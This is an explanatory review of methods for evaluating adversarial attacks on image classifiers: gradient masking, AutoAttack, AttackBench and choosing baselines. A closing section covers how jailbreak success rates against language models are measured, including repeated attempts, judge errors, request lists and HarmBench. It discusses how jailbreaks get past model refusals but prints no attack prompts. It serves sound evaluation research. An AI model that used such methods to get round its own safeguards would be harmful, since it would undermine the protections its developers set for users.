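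Fort also attacked a stronger version of the defence, which combines all 54 layers of the network, and reported a preliminary accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100. This doesn't contradict the corrected 13.6%, which is for a different model. The new figure is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and Fort co-invented the defence.

His second objection is that some successful attacks change what people see. He showed a lecture audience an attacked picture of a house that the model called a road, and one of the sea that it called a mountain. Most of the audience, choosing from a short list of labels, agreed with the model. If an attack turns a house into a road, the model's new answer isn't an error. But two selected images are weak evidence of how often this happens, and Zhang and colleagues found recognisable changes in only some of their adversarial examples.

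### Warning signs of gradient masking

Masked gradients can be zero, as with rounding, or noisy, as with random inputs. They can also be accurate for the current image but useless a short distance away, as with k-winners-take-all. Three common warning signs can reveal masking, but their absence doesn't rule it out.

If a black-box attack beats a white-box attack on the same model, the white-box attack must have missed adversarial examples, which is one sign that AutoAttack may not be able to judge the defence. Square Attack did this on k-winners-take-all, where it gave the lower accuracy figure of 7.40% with 30 restarts. Because of this defence, Croce and colleagues added a warning to AutoAttack that appears when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks.

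The sign doesn't identify the cause, which may be a badly chosen loss or step size. It also doesn't prove that a defence is worthless, since the MNIST network by Mądry and colleagues showed the same sign but kept more than 88% accuracy. Masking can go undetected if the black-box attack also fails. The leaderboard flags k-winners-take-all and the neural ODE model as possibly unreliable, but doesn't flag either MeanSparse model.

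If a single-step attack beats a multi-step attack when both use the target model's own gradients, that is another warning sign. It suggests that the later steps follow gradients that don't point toward adversarial examples, or that the steps are too small. But in a transfer attack, FGSM can beat I-FGSM simply because it overfits less to the source model.

Reddy, Pant and colleagues (2020), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness*, tested networks that imitate the way the eye samples a scene. The improvement over ordinary networks was larger under PGD than under FGSM, which the researchers took as a good sign because PGD is the stronger attack. But this comparison can't rule out gradient masking, which has to be judged from the defended network's own accuracies. Suppose an ordinary network has 40% accuracy under FGSM and 10% under PGD. A defended network with 50% and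 30% has a larger improvement under PGD and shows no sign of masking. A defended network with 50% and 55% also has a larger improvement under PGD, but its higher accuracy under the stronger attack is a clear sign of masking.

The last sign that an attack is failing is that it can't reach 100% success even with an unlimited budget. With no limit, an attacker could replace every image with a picture of something else, so accuracy should fall to zero. The networks by Reddy and colleagues passed a version of this check on CIFAR-10, with accuracy near zero at a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255. Passing shows only that the attack works over large distances. Unlimited attacks also worked well on Ensemble Everything Everywhere, producing recognisable cats, but its gradients were a poor guide for attacks within 8/255.

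Zimmermann and colleagues devised a more direct test of the attack instead of the defence. The experimenter replaces the network's last layer and retrains it so that every image has a known adversarial example nearby. A sufficiently strong attack should find them all. When Zhang and colleagues ran this test on the original evaluation of Ensemble Everything Everywhere, the attack passed only 60% of the time. That result can't be used to predict the defence's true accuracy, but it would have shown Fort and Lakshminarayanan that their attack was too weak.

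### Fixed tests and adaptive attacks

The demand for adaptive attacks, which are designed for one particular defence, comes mainly from three works. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed how BPDA and EoT can defeat defences with unusable gradients. Carlini and colleagues (2019) advised researchers on how to test defences, including by comparing black-box and white-box attacks. Tramèr and colleagues (2020) then broke 13 defences, some of which had survived adaptive attacks by their own designers.

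A fixed test makes published figures easier to compare and prevents designers from weakening the attack's settings. RobustBench also runs AutoAttack itself instead of relying on the designers' figures. But designers can adjust a defence until it passes a public test that never changes, perhaps without realising that they are only hiding the defence's gradients. Croce and colleagues invite adaptive attacks partly to prevent this.

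Adaptive attacks find more adversarial examples, but they take time and depend on the attacker's skill. A failed adaptive attack is weak evidence of robustness, especially when the defence's own designers ran it, because they have little reason to keep trying. Defences tested with different adaptive attacks are also hard to compare. A custom attack can also contain errors, as the first re-test of Ensemble Everything Everywhere showed, that developers would probably have fixed long ago in a widely used program.

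Zhang and colleagues argue that breaking a defence now rarely takes new ideas, only the careful use of known ones. Their own attack supports this because it used only existing techniques, although they still had to recognise that CrossMax was the obstacle and decide what to replace it with. They also ask for especially strong evidence when a defence revives an approach that has failed before. Combining several altered versions of an image is one such approach. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) had already used adaptive attacks to show that ensembles based on image transformations were less robust than expected.

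RobustBench uses both kinds of test. It reports the AutoAttack figure for comparison but ranks models by the best known accuracy. This works because every valid adversarial example counts against a model, whichever attack found it. The ranking still favours models that attackers have studied less. MeanSparse lost first place after an attack with BPDA. Many of the models whose two figures agree may never have faced an attack designed for them.

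## PGD and AutoAttack as baselines for a new attack

How an attacker found an adversarial example matters when comparing attacks, though not when judging a defence. One attack may succeed on more images than another only because it used more computation, or because the other ran with poor settings. Papers that propose a new white-box attack usually compare it with PGD or AutoAttack, but a higher success rate than either can be very weak evidence that the new attack is better.

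*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) introduces a fast form of adversarial training and reports a typical gap between PGD and AutoAttack. A CIFAR-10 network trained this way has 51.31% accuracy under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack, both at 8/255. A new attack that reduced this network's accuracy to 46% would beat PGD by about 5 points but still be weaker than AutoAttack, a set of attacks from 2020. That wouldn't make it a bad attack, because AutoAttack can use nearly 90 times as much computation as one 50-step run of PGD.

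### AttackBench

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of about 20 gradient-based attacks under the same computation limit. Each attack gets at most 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting both forward passes, which compute the output, and backward passes, which compute the gradient. An attack that needs one of each per step can take 1,000 steps. Counting steps instead would be less fair because some versions of FAB use two backward passes when one is enough.

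The benchmark's code wraps the network and counts the passes through it. When an attack reaches the pass limit, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack can finish without crashing but makes no more progress. The wrapper also saves the smallest successful change to the image, because some programs return the last image they tried even if an earlier one was better.

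PGD looks for an adversarial example within a fixed limit on the size of the change to the image, while FAB looks for the smallest change that produces one. To compare them, Cinà and colleagues ran each fixed-limit attack ten times per image with different limits. Under L∞, the first limit is 1/255, and it doubles after a failure and halves after a success. Once one limit has failed and another has succeeded, the search narrows the range between them to find the smallest limit at which the attack succeeds. With ten runs per image, PGD gets about 100 steps at each limit.

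Every attack then has a smallest distance for each image, from which the benchmark computes a score called optimality. In this invented example, a model classifies four images correctly, and the distances are in units of 1/255:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Area under the curve | Optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 2 | 4 | 10 | 12 | 5.5 | 83% |
| Attack B | 2 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 5.25 | 92% |
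| Best of both | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 100% |

With a limit of 4, A breaks two images and B breaks one. With a limit of 6, A still breaks two and B breaks three, so the better attack depends on the limit. Optimality avoids choosing one. It uses the curve of robust accuracy against the perturbation limit, up to ε₀, the limit at which the best known attack on each image has broken them all. Here ε₀ is 8. The area under an attack's curve is its average distance, with anything above 8 counted as 8. If ρ is the model's clean accuracy, then

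optimality = (ρ·ε₀ − area for this attack) / (ρ·ε₀ − area for the best of all attacks)

For attack A, this is (8 − 5.5) / (8 − 5) = 0.83. An attack that finds nothing within ε₀ scores 0, and one that matches the best known distance on every image scores 1. The true smallest distances are unknown, so a better attack added later would lower the other attacks' scores.

### Results under L∞

Cinà and colleagues averaged each attack's optimality over five CIFAR-10 networks. The table shows the scores for three of the networks and the average over all five. The averages for PGD and FAB are calculated from the individual scores. PGD's results come from AdvLib, the library in which it did best, and the results for APGD and FAB come from their inventors' code.

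| Attack | Undefended | Adversarially trained | k-winners-take-all | Average, 5 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, targeted | 99.5 | 99.8 | 94.7 | 97.6 |
| APGD | 99.0 | 98.4 | 93.2 | 97.5 |
| PGD | 96.9 | 95.9 | 81.9 | 93.2 |
| FAB | 97.7 | 96.6 | 0.8 | 77.7 |
| FGSM | 56.2 | 60.3 | 51.8 | 62.9 |

APGD ranks first even though it divides its passes among ten limits. PGD is about 4 points behind on average, and more than half of that gap comes from k-winners-take-all, the defence whose gradients change abruptly. On the other four networks, PGD is only 2 to 4 points behind. FAB is close to APGD on those four but fails almost completely on k-winners-take-all, as it did in AutoAttack's re-test. No attack that ranks first under any of the four distance measures uses a fixed step size.

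No attack reaches 100%, so even the best one misses some smaller perturbations that others find. The benchmark doesn't rank AutoAttack as a whole or include attacks that don't use gradients, such as Square Attack.

There is a conflict of interest in the benchmark, as there was in AutoAttack's re-test. The best attacks are σ-zero under L0, which counts changed values, and DDN under L2. Researchers behind the benchmark helped to invent both, and two of them also wrote AdvLib, one of the best-performing libraries. The L∞ ranking is less open to this objection because its leading attacks come from Croce and Hein.

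### One name, several attacks

The benchmark took its implementations from six public libraries as well as the inventors' own code and ran nearly all of them with default settings. Here is the optimality of PGD from four of the libraries:

| Library | Undefended, L∞ | Adversarially trained, L∞ | Adversarially trained, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvLib | 96.9 | 95.9 | 29.4 |
| Foolbox | 95.4 | 94.6 | 86.4 |
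| TorchAttacks | 88.6 | 97.8 | 94.9 |
| ART | 77.4 | 96.8 | 93.3 |

On the undefended network, a new attack with a score of 90 would beat ART's PGD by 13 points and lose to AdvLib's by 7. AdvLib's PGD is by far the worst of the four in the L2 column, so always using AdvLib wouldn't guarantee a strong baseline. If a paper reports its baseline only as "PGD", without naming the implementation, readers can't tell how strong that baseline was.

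The differences for APGD are about as large. Under L1, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, the original code scores 90.9% on CIFAR-10 and ART's version about 26%. Cinà and colleagues traced the gap to the number of random starts, which is five by default in ART and one in the original. The extra starts use up the passes at one limit before the search can try smaller ones, so ART's low score comes partly from the benchmark's design. In a test at a single fixed limit with no cap on passes, five starts would make the attack stronger.

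On ImageNet under L∞, AdvLib's version of APGD scores 97% and the original scores 39.1%. Cinà and colleagues note that AdvLib uses the DLR loss by default, while the original uses cross-entropy. The loss may not fully explain the gap, because on CIFAR-10 the original is about a point ahead.

On each CIFAR-10 network, TorchAttacks' version of APGD made one forward pass per image and no backward passes, so it never searched for an adversarial example. When Cinà and colleagues ran it on one image at a time, it performed about as well as the original, which suggests a fault in how it handles batches. The detailed results give the failed runs L∞ scores of 56% to 66%, although by definition they should be zero. The scores of attacks that rarely succeed are therefore unreliable. This doesn't affect the leading L∞ attacks, which succeed on at least 99.8% of images.

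### A fair PGD baseline

A fair comparison can start by giving PGD as many passes through the network as the new attack. If the new attack uses ten random starts of 100 steps, PGD should also get 1,000 steps in total. It is less clear how to divide them between restarts and longer runs, because a longer run gains little if the step size is badly chosen. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps on four defended networks, trying seven step sizes from ε/100 to 2ε. APGD reached a higher loss than all seven versions at every number of iterations they compared, and it almost always reduced the networks' accuracy further.

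APGD is therefore a better default baseline than PGD, and it doesn't require the experimenter to choose a step size. However, PGD with very large steps sometimes does better on models with masked gradients. The new attack and the baseline must also use the same loss. If the new attack uses a loss based on logits and PGD uses cross-entropy, the comparison may only repeat the known result that cross-entropy fails on some models.

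Tuning can favour the new attack even when both attacks use the same number of passes through the network. Suppose its inventors try 30 combinations of step size, momentum and loss on three networks, then report the best one on the same three networks next to PGD with default settings. Testing on new images wouldn't correct this, because the settings may suit those three networks rather than the images used for tuning.

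AttackBench shows how much the choice of network can affect a comparison. On the adversarially trained network in the tables above, AdvLib's L∞ version of CW, the attack that gave the CW loss its name, scores 94.9%, against 95.9% for PGD. On a network with another form of adversarial training, CW scores 0.6% and PGD 97.3%. Testing only on the first network would make the two attacks look equally good.

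Cinà and colleagues average over several networks partly to discourage attacks that work well on only one. But their networks are public, so someone could still tune a new attack on them. A stricter test would be to choose the settings on one group of networks and report results on another, with as many tuning trials for PGD as for the new attack. AutoAttack's settings are fixed, so it needs no tuning.

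### Single attacks and AutoAttack

AutoAttack's cost on an image that resists all four of its attacks follows from its settings:

| Component | Passes per image |
|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | 200 |
| APGD with targeted DLR | 1,800 |
| Targeted FAB | at least 1,800 |
| Square Attack | 5,000 |
| Total | at least 8,800 |

This is more than four times the limit in AttackBench, although an experimenter can save computation by skipping images on which an earlier component has already succeeded. A single attack may also lose to AutoAttack only because AutoAttack combines four attacks. On one network by Wang and Zhang, the best component, FAB, leaves 31.19% accuracy, and the four together leave 29.35%. A new attack that left 30% would therefore lose to AutoAttack despite being stronger than each of its components.

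Claims of speed have the opposite problem, because AutoAttack is slow on ordinary models. In Croce and Hein's main results, targeted APGD alone comes within 0.1 points of AutoAttack on 25 of 46 models. On the network by Carmon and colleagues, accuracy is 59.54% under targeted APGD and 59.53% under AutoAttack. A new attack could therefore match AutoAttack on many models with about a fifth of the passes, simply by leaving out three of its components.

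AutoAttack includes those components for models on which targeted APGD falls well short, such as k-winners-take-all. A paper that claims to match AutoAttack with less computation should therefore include targeted APGD as a baseline and test on models with masked gradients as well as ordinary ones.

Some evaluations add another attack to AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues mention that Gowal and colleagues test their defences with AutoAttack plus MultiTargeted, an attack that aims at several wrong labels in turn, and sometimes get a slightly lower accuracy than with AutoAttack alone. This improves the evaluation of the defence, but it is weak evidence for the added attack, because adding an attack can never raise the measured accuracy. The proper comparison is with AutoAttack given the same extra computation for more random starts or target labels.

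How much a stronger attack can gain over AutoAttack depends on the model. On most models in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, no known attack does noticeably better than AutoAttack. Attackers may have studied many of those models very little, but a claim to beat AutoAttack by several percentage points on ordinary adversarially trained networks would still need strong evidence. The large gains so far come from attacks adapted to defences that hinder gradient-based attacks, such as Ensemble Everything Everywhere, so the same attacks may not beat AutoAttack on other models.

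### Undefended models

Strong white-box attacks succeed on nearly every image against an undefended model, so their success rates can differ only slightly. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Beyond Accuracy*, which ranks 326 ImageNet models on nine qualities. Their usual measure of adversarial robustness is the geometric mean of the shares of clean accuracy that a model keeps under FGSM and under PGD. When they used AutoAttack instead, the average over all models fell from 0.2 to 0.04, and nearly all models without adversarial training fell below 0.1.

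They concluded that AutoAttack was too strong to be useful for their ranking of models. Its strength also makes it hard to rank attacks. If the models keep on average only 4% of their clean accuracy under AutoAttack, even a perfect attack with the same limit could gain only that 4%. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM succeeded on 99.6% and 99.9% of 1,000 images on the source model, a difference of three images that chance could easily produce.

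Undefended models can still separate weak attacks from strong ones, so they are convenient for a paper with a weak baseline. Hesse and colleagues compared 19 ordinary networks with versions trained by newer recipes without adversarial training, and 11 other networks with adversarially trained versions.

| Group | FGSM and PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 19 ordinary networks | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| The same designs, trained for 600 epochs by a newer recipe | 0.47 | 0.05 |
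| 11 adversarially trained networks | 0.52 | 0.68 |

Under FGSM and PGD, the networks trained with the 600-epoch recipe look almost as robust as the adversarially trained ones. AutoAttack removes nearly all of that apparent robustness, so gradient masking is a likely cause. If the same FGSM and PGD runs were the only baselines, almost any competent new attack on these networks would seem like a large advance.

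The last row also shows that the two tests aren't directly comparable. The adversarially trained networks keep more of their accuracy under AutoAttack than under the weaker attacks, which would be very surprising if the perturbation limits were equal. The limits probably differed, so the fall from 0.2 to 0.04 doesn't measure exactly how much stronger AutoAttack is.

Attacks are easier to compare on adversarially trained models because these models' accuracy under attack is usually well above zero. An experimenter who must use undefended models can lower the perturbation limit until the attacks fail on a reasonable share of images, or measure the smallest successful perturbation, as AttackBench does. Even then, targeted APGD and PGD differ by only 2.6 points of optimality on the undefended CIFAR-10 network, compared with 12.8 on k-winners-take-all.

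### AutoAttack's components as transfer attacks

AutoAttack is strong in the white-box setting, but it isn't necessarily a strong transfer attack. *Adversarial Example Games* (Bose, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) tested its components as transfer attacks. The paper's own attack, AEG, trains a generator to make adversarial examples against a classifier that learns to label them correctly. Once trained, the generator attacks a new target without querying it.

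The white-box and query attacks ran for ten times their usual number of iterations or queries on the source model, then had a single attempt on each target. The perturbation limits were 0.3 on MNIST and about 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The table gives the targets' average error rates in per cent, including any errors on clean images. MI is MI-FGSM, and DI here also uses momentum.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
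|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | 95.8 | 97.5 |
| APGD with DLR | 83.9 | 90.7 |
| FAB | 5.4 | 10.4 |
| Square Attack | 60.9 | 21.9 |
| AutoAttack | 84.4 | 91.0 |
| MI | 93.7 | 99.9 |
| DI | 95.9 | 99.9 |
| AEG | 98.9 | 98.5 |

AutoAttack transfers less well than APGD with cross-entropy, one of its components. On the source model, AutoAttack can't do worse than any component, because it counts a success if any of them succeeds. For transfer, it has to return one image, and it chooses that image by success on the source model, which poorly predicts success on other models. Its error rates are nearly the same as those of APGD with DLR, so most of the images it returned may have come from that component.

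FAB's 10.4% on CIFAR-10 is no higher than an ordinary error rate. In a related experiment, Bose and colleagues report average clean errors between 6.8% and 13.1% for five CIFAR-10 architectures. They suggest that different networks learn similar decision boundaries, but with enough differences to defeat an attack that makes the smallest possible change.

Suppose the source's boundary is 3/255 away from an image and the target's is 4/255 away in the same direction. FAB stops just past 3/255, so the target still gives the right label. An attack that uses the full 8/255 limit in that direction fools both. This explanation is plausible, but Bose and colleagues present it only as a hypothesis. One way to test it is to stretch each of FAB's changes to the full limit and send the images to the targets again. If the error rate stayed low, FAB's directions would be at fault as well as its distances.

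For the same reason, AttackBench's optimality score is unsuitable for choosing a transfer attack. The score is highest for attacks whose examples end as close to the boundary as possible, and those examples have the least margin for differences between networks.

Square Attack was designed to improve its image using the target model's scores, but here it could use only the source model's. Its low error rates show that it is a poor transfer attack, but they are not evidence that it is a poor query attack.

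Bose and colleagues conclude that APGD is less effective than attacks built for transfer. On CIFAR-10, APGD with cross-entropy loses to MI and DI, but on MNIST it beats MI and practically ties with DI. It also beats TID, a translation-invariant attack, on both datasets. MI and DI tie at 99.9% on CIFAR-10, so those targets were too easy to rank the leading attacks, perhaps because they shared the source model's architecture. In a harder test, which transferred examples from a ResNet-18 to a wide ResNet, MI reached 63.1% and DI 74.0%, but Bose and colleagues didn't include APGD.

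Harder tests elsewhere give strong evidence that plain white-box attacks are weak baselines for transfer attacks. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, for example, MEF's average transfer rate was about eight times PGD's. A new transfer attack that beats only PGD or AutoAttack may still be worse than many older transfer attacks.

### Matching the baseline to the claim

The right baseline depends on the improvement claimed for the new attack. In every row, the older attack should get as much computation and tuning as the new one.

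| Claim | Baseline | Suitable targets |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger white-box attack at a fixed limit | Targeted APGD and well-tuned PGD, with AutoAttack as a reference | Adversarially trained models not used for tuning |
| As strong as AutoAttack but cheaper | Targeted APGD alone, at several numbers of passes | Ordinary defended models and models with masked gradients |
| Finds examples that AutoAttack misses | AutoAttack with the same amount of extra computation | Models on which its components disagree, as well as ordinary ones |
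| Finds smaller changes | DDN for L2, and APGD with a search over limits | Any model, including undefended ones |
| Transfers better | The strongest known combination of older transfer attacks | Several architectures, standard and defended |
| Needs fewer queries | Square Attack, or Hybrid-Square if the new attack uses source models | Models whose scores both attacks can see |
| Breaks one particular defence | AutoAttack and the best published adaptive attack on that defence | The original defence, unmodified |

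## Comparing attack success rates on language models

A program can tell whether an attack on an image classifier succeeded by comparing two labels. A language model returns free text, and most attacks on it, known as jailbreaks, try to get an answer that its developers trained it to refuse. A person or an automated judge therefore has to decide whether each answer counts as a success. The model may also answer the same request differently each time, and researchers use different lists of harmful requests. The judging, the variation between answers and the choice of requests can each change the success rate even when the attack and the model stay the same.

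### When two rates measure the same thing

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat a success rate as an estimate, like the survival rate in a medical trial. They argue that success rates can be compared only if the quantities they estimate are comparable (conceptual coherence) and the rates estimate those quantities accurately (measurement validity). To define the quantity, a researcher has to state which answers count as harmful, which population of requests matters, and what the attacker may do.

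Chouldechova and colleagues found that a comparison on Llama 2, an open model from 2023, failed the first condition. Huang and colleagues had reported a success rate of 89% for their own attack and 31% for GCG, an older attack that uses gradients. For their own attack, they collected 392 answers to each request and had a scoring program pick the most harmful-looking one for the final judgement, whereas they judged a single answer for GCG. A larger sample would not fix this, just as more patients would not fix a trial that compared two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under an old one.

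In effect, one attack had 392 attempts at each request and the other had one. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. The newer attack may still be better, but we can't tell from these figures. GCG produces 500 candidate inputs per request as it runs, so a fairer test would have judged the answers to 392 of them.

### Several attempts at each request

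If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The same attack on the same model can therefore have a single-attempt success rate of 5% and a best-of-ten rate of 40%.

The formula applies to one request, so it can't convert one average rate into the other. In these three invented cases, an attack on 100 requests always has an average single-attempt rate of 5%:

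| Chance of success per attempt | Single attempt | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 5% on every request | 5% | 40% |
| 50% on 10 requests, 0% on the rest | 5% | 10% |
| 100% on 5 requests, 0% on the rest | 5% | 5% |

Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect when they repeated part of the Llama 2 experiment with 100 requests. They took 49 answers per request at each of 49 settings that control how randomly the model picks words. The single-attempt rate stayed near 20% except at the most random settings. The best-of-49 rate rose with randomness because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one. Much of the increase therefore came from counting the best of many attempts, whereas Huang and colleagues had concluded that some settings make the model more vulnerable.

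Repeating the unmodified request is also a strong baseline. Chu and colleagues gave each of 17 jailbreaks about 50 attempts per request but tried the unmodified requests only once. On the smallest Llama 2 model, the unmodified requests succeeded 31% of the time. This rose to 83% when Chouldechova and colleagues gave them 50 attempts with highly random sampling. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had scored 88%, and most had scored below 60%. The two experiments used different judges, so the 5-point gap means little, but the results don't show that most of the jailbreaks beat repeating the request. Just as PGD should get as much computation as a new attack, the unmodified requests should therefore get as much computation and as many attempts as a new jailbreak.

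Both ways of counting are valid. Someone with a copy of the model can try as often as they like, while a company may notice and block a user who sends hundreds of similar requests. A curve of success rate against the number of attempts covers both cases, as it does for query attacks on classifiers.

### Judges that make mistakes

Another language model usually judges whether an attack succeeded. A measured success rate on an image classifier can only be too low, but on a language model it can also be too high, because the judge may flag harmless answers as harmful.

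Changing the judge can reverse a ranking of models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak whose success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% under a judge based on ChatGPT. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) compared two popular judges on more than five million answers and found differences of up to 25% for particular attacks and 24% across models. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changes to an answer, such as a different style, could raise a judge's false negative rate (the share of harmful answers it misses) by up to 24 percentage points.

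Judge errors also accumulate over attempts. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its answers. If those errors are independent, 100 attempts per request produce a measured success rate of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Combining several attacks, as AutoAttack does, would accumulate false successes in the same way.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared a judge's verdicts with human labels for 6,642 answers from four open models. In one comparison, an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request had the highest success rate according to the judge. The paper then multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision for that attack, meaning the share of flagged answers that people also rated harmful. After this correction, the same attack ranked last.

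That correction is rough because it ignores harmful answers that the judge missed and can overcorrect when a request has several flagged answers. If five flagged answers each have an independent 30% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is 83%. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first.

Their main finding, that judges do little better than chance, also comes from a selective sample. People labelled only answers that one judge had already flagged as harmful, so that judge was wrong about every harmless answer in the sample. These answers were probably unusually hard for other judges too. The result is therefore little evidence of how accurate those judges are on ordinary answers, most of which are plain refusals.

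### Correcting a success rate for judge error

A researcher who knows how often the judge errs can correct a single-attempt rate. Sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of harmless answers that it passes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from medical testing:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

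An example by Chouldechova and colleagues shows why the correction needs the judge's error rates for each model separately. Two systems each give harmful answers to half of all requests, and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but it measures an attack success rate of 46% for one and 60% for the other. The judge's sensitivity and specificity below follow from these figures.

| | System A | System B |
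|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 76% | 90% |
| Judge's specificity | 84% | 70% |
| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |

For system B, the corrected rate is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.60 = 50%. For system A, it is (0.46 + 0.84 − 1) / (0.76 + 0.84 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.60 = 50%. The apparent 14-point difference in safety came entirely from the judge's errors.

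Applying system B's error rates to system A would give 0.16 / 0.60, or about 27%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 46%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises researchers who use the same error rates for several models to justify doing so. It also warns that a small remaining bias can put the wrong model ahead when two are nearly tied.

The correction makes the result less precise because the judge's error rates are also estimates. Suppose the 60% for system B came from 400 requests, and people had checked the judge on 100 harmful and 100 harmless answers. The 95% margin of error would be about 5 points for the measured rate and about 12 for the corrected one. Correcting a best-of-ten rate is harder, since the judge has ten chances to make a mistake on each request.

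### Lists of requests

Harmless requests on a list of supposedly harmful ones can inflate an attack's success rate, just as images that a classifier gets wrong without an attack can. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests meant to violate the usage policies of large AI companies. The models they tested complied with 31% to 52% of the requests without any jailbreak, and with 80% to 94% in some categories. One request in the adult-content category asked for tips on using adult dating apps.

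Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests about political activities with OpenAI's policy from around that time. Complying with one request would clearly have broken the policy, complying with two others clearly would not have, and the remaining seven were borderline. Many of the ten asked whether the model could do something instead of asking it to do it. The list therefore can't support Chu and colleagues' claim that a success rate above 80% in this category was a sign that jailbreaks got past OpenAI's ban.

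Success rates for different categories are also hard to compare, because nobody has matched the difficulty of the requests. A model that fails more often on hate speech than on crime may have faced harder requests about hate speech.

Most lists are also short. Beyer and colleagues found that common lists contain 100 to 500 requests and that some papers use as few as 40 of them. With 75 successes on 150 requests, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 42% to 58%, not counting judge error. A defence can also look stronger than it is if it was trained on requests from the list used to test it.

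Implementation details matter about as much as they did for PGD. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on one Llama 3.1 model with several reasonable choices of message format, numerical precision and filtering. The attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and it fell to 47% when they left out the system message, the standing instructions that come before a user's request.

### Transfer between models

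On language models, the gap between an attack's success on its source models, those it was optimised against, and its success on other models can be at least as wide as on classifiers. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested more than 40 open models that take both images and text. They found that images optimised to jailbreak particular models always worked on those models but rarely on others. Transfer was strong only when the source models were very similar to the target.

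The targets were also all open models, so the study didn't measure success on commercial systems. Schaeffer and colleagues contrast their results with earlier reports of text jailbreaks that did transfer to commercial models, and they don't claim that transferable image jailbreaks are impossible.

### Attempts at a common standard

*HarmBench* (2024) was an early attempt to make jailbreak results comparable, and its first evaluation covered 18 attack methods and 33 language models. According to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026), HarmBench standardized the categories of harmful request and the scoring procedure, and supplied a trained judge.

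Later projects have tried to improve individual parts. Beyer and colleagues point to AILuminate, a larger set of requests from the industry group MLCommons, and to shared toolboxes from 2025 and 2026, including one of their own. *A Coin Flip for Safety* introduces ReliableBench, which keeps the 41 HarmBench requests whose answers are easiest to judge. This raises the judges' average accuracy on the audited answers from 57% to 70%, which is still low. Choosing easy cases may also leave out subtler harms such as propaganda.

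The judge still needs to be checked under any of these standards, because a shared judge can make different mistakes on different models, as it did with systems A and B. In October 2026, *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* reported that the ranking of seven models still depended on how success was measured. In the same tests, rewording requests before the model saw them cut the attack success rate on one model from 45% to 5%, but the rate on another rose from 50% to 60%. Those figures came from a rule-based judge and are provisional.

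### Whether language models can have an AutoAttack

HarmBench and its successors standardise requests, code and judges, but don't provide a fixed attack for testing every new defence. In *Position* (2025), Rando, Zhang and colleagues give reasons to doubt that anyone can build one. Their co-authors Carlini and Tramèr helped break the 13 image defences in 2020.

AutoAttack requires an exact definition of success and a limit on how much each pixel may change. Attacks on language models try to get harmful answers, but "harmful" has no exact definition. Attacks on images need the limit because a large enough change to the image makes the new label correct. Developers want a language model never to give certain answers, whatever the input, so their goal doesn't imply a similar limit. Without one, however, even asking the model to repeat harmful text included in the request could count as a success.

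The search is also harder because words, unlike pixel values, can't change gradually along a gradient. Researchers often maximise the probability that the answer begins with a phrase agreeing to the request, but the model may still refuse in the next sentence. Rando and colleagues report that human experts found stronger attacks than automated methods did. Companies also update commercial models without notice, so a result may be impossible to reproduce a month later.

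One argument for a standard attack on language models is that an artificial problem was useful for testing image classifiers. Real attackers needn't keep pixel changes within 8/255, but the limit allowed fair comparisons, and resisting such small changes was necessary for robustness. Rando and colleagues say researchers could set similar limits for text, such as a maximum length for anything the attacker adds, and they favour narrow problems of this kind for scientific work. RobustBench also restricted its scope by excluding defences that AutoAttack couldn't evaluate.

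*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) presents an automated attack and claims that it works without changes on new models and on systems with several layers of defence. The paper also states that language models have no equivalent of AutoAttack yet and describes its method as a step towards one.

AutoAttack became a standard baseline through a re-test of published defences, and anyone could check the adversarial examples it found. In a similar re-test of language-model defences, people would need to check a large sample of the answers for each model and attack. This looks feasible for open models if the number of attempts is fixed and nearly everyone agrees that the requests are harmful. Nobody has yet shown how a fixed attack could serve as a baseline for commercial systems that keep changing, or for harms that people disagree about.
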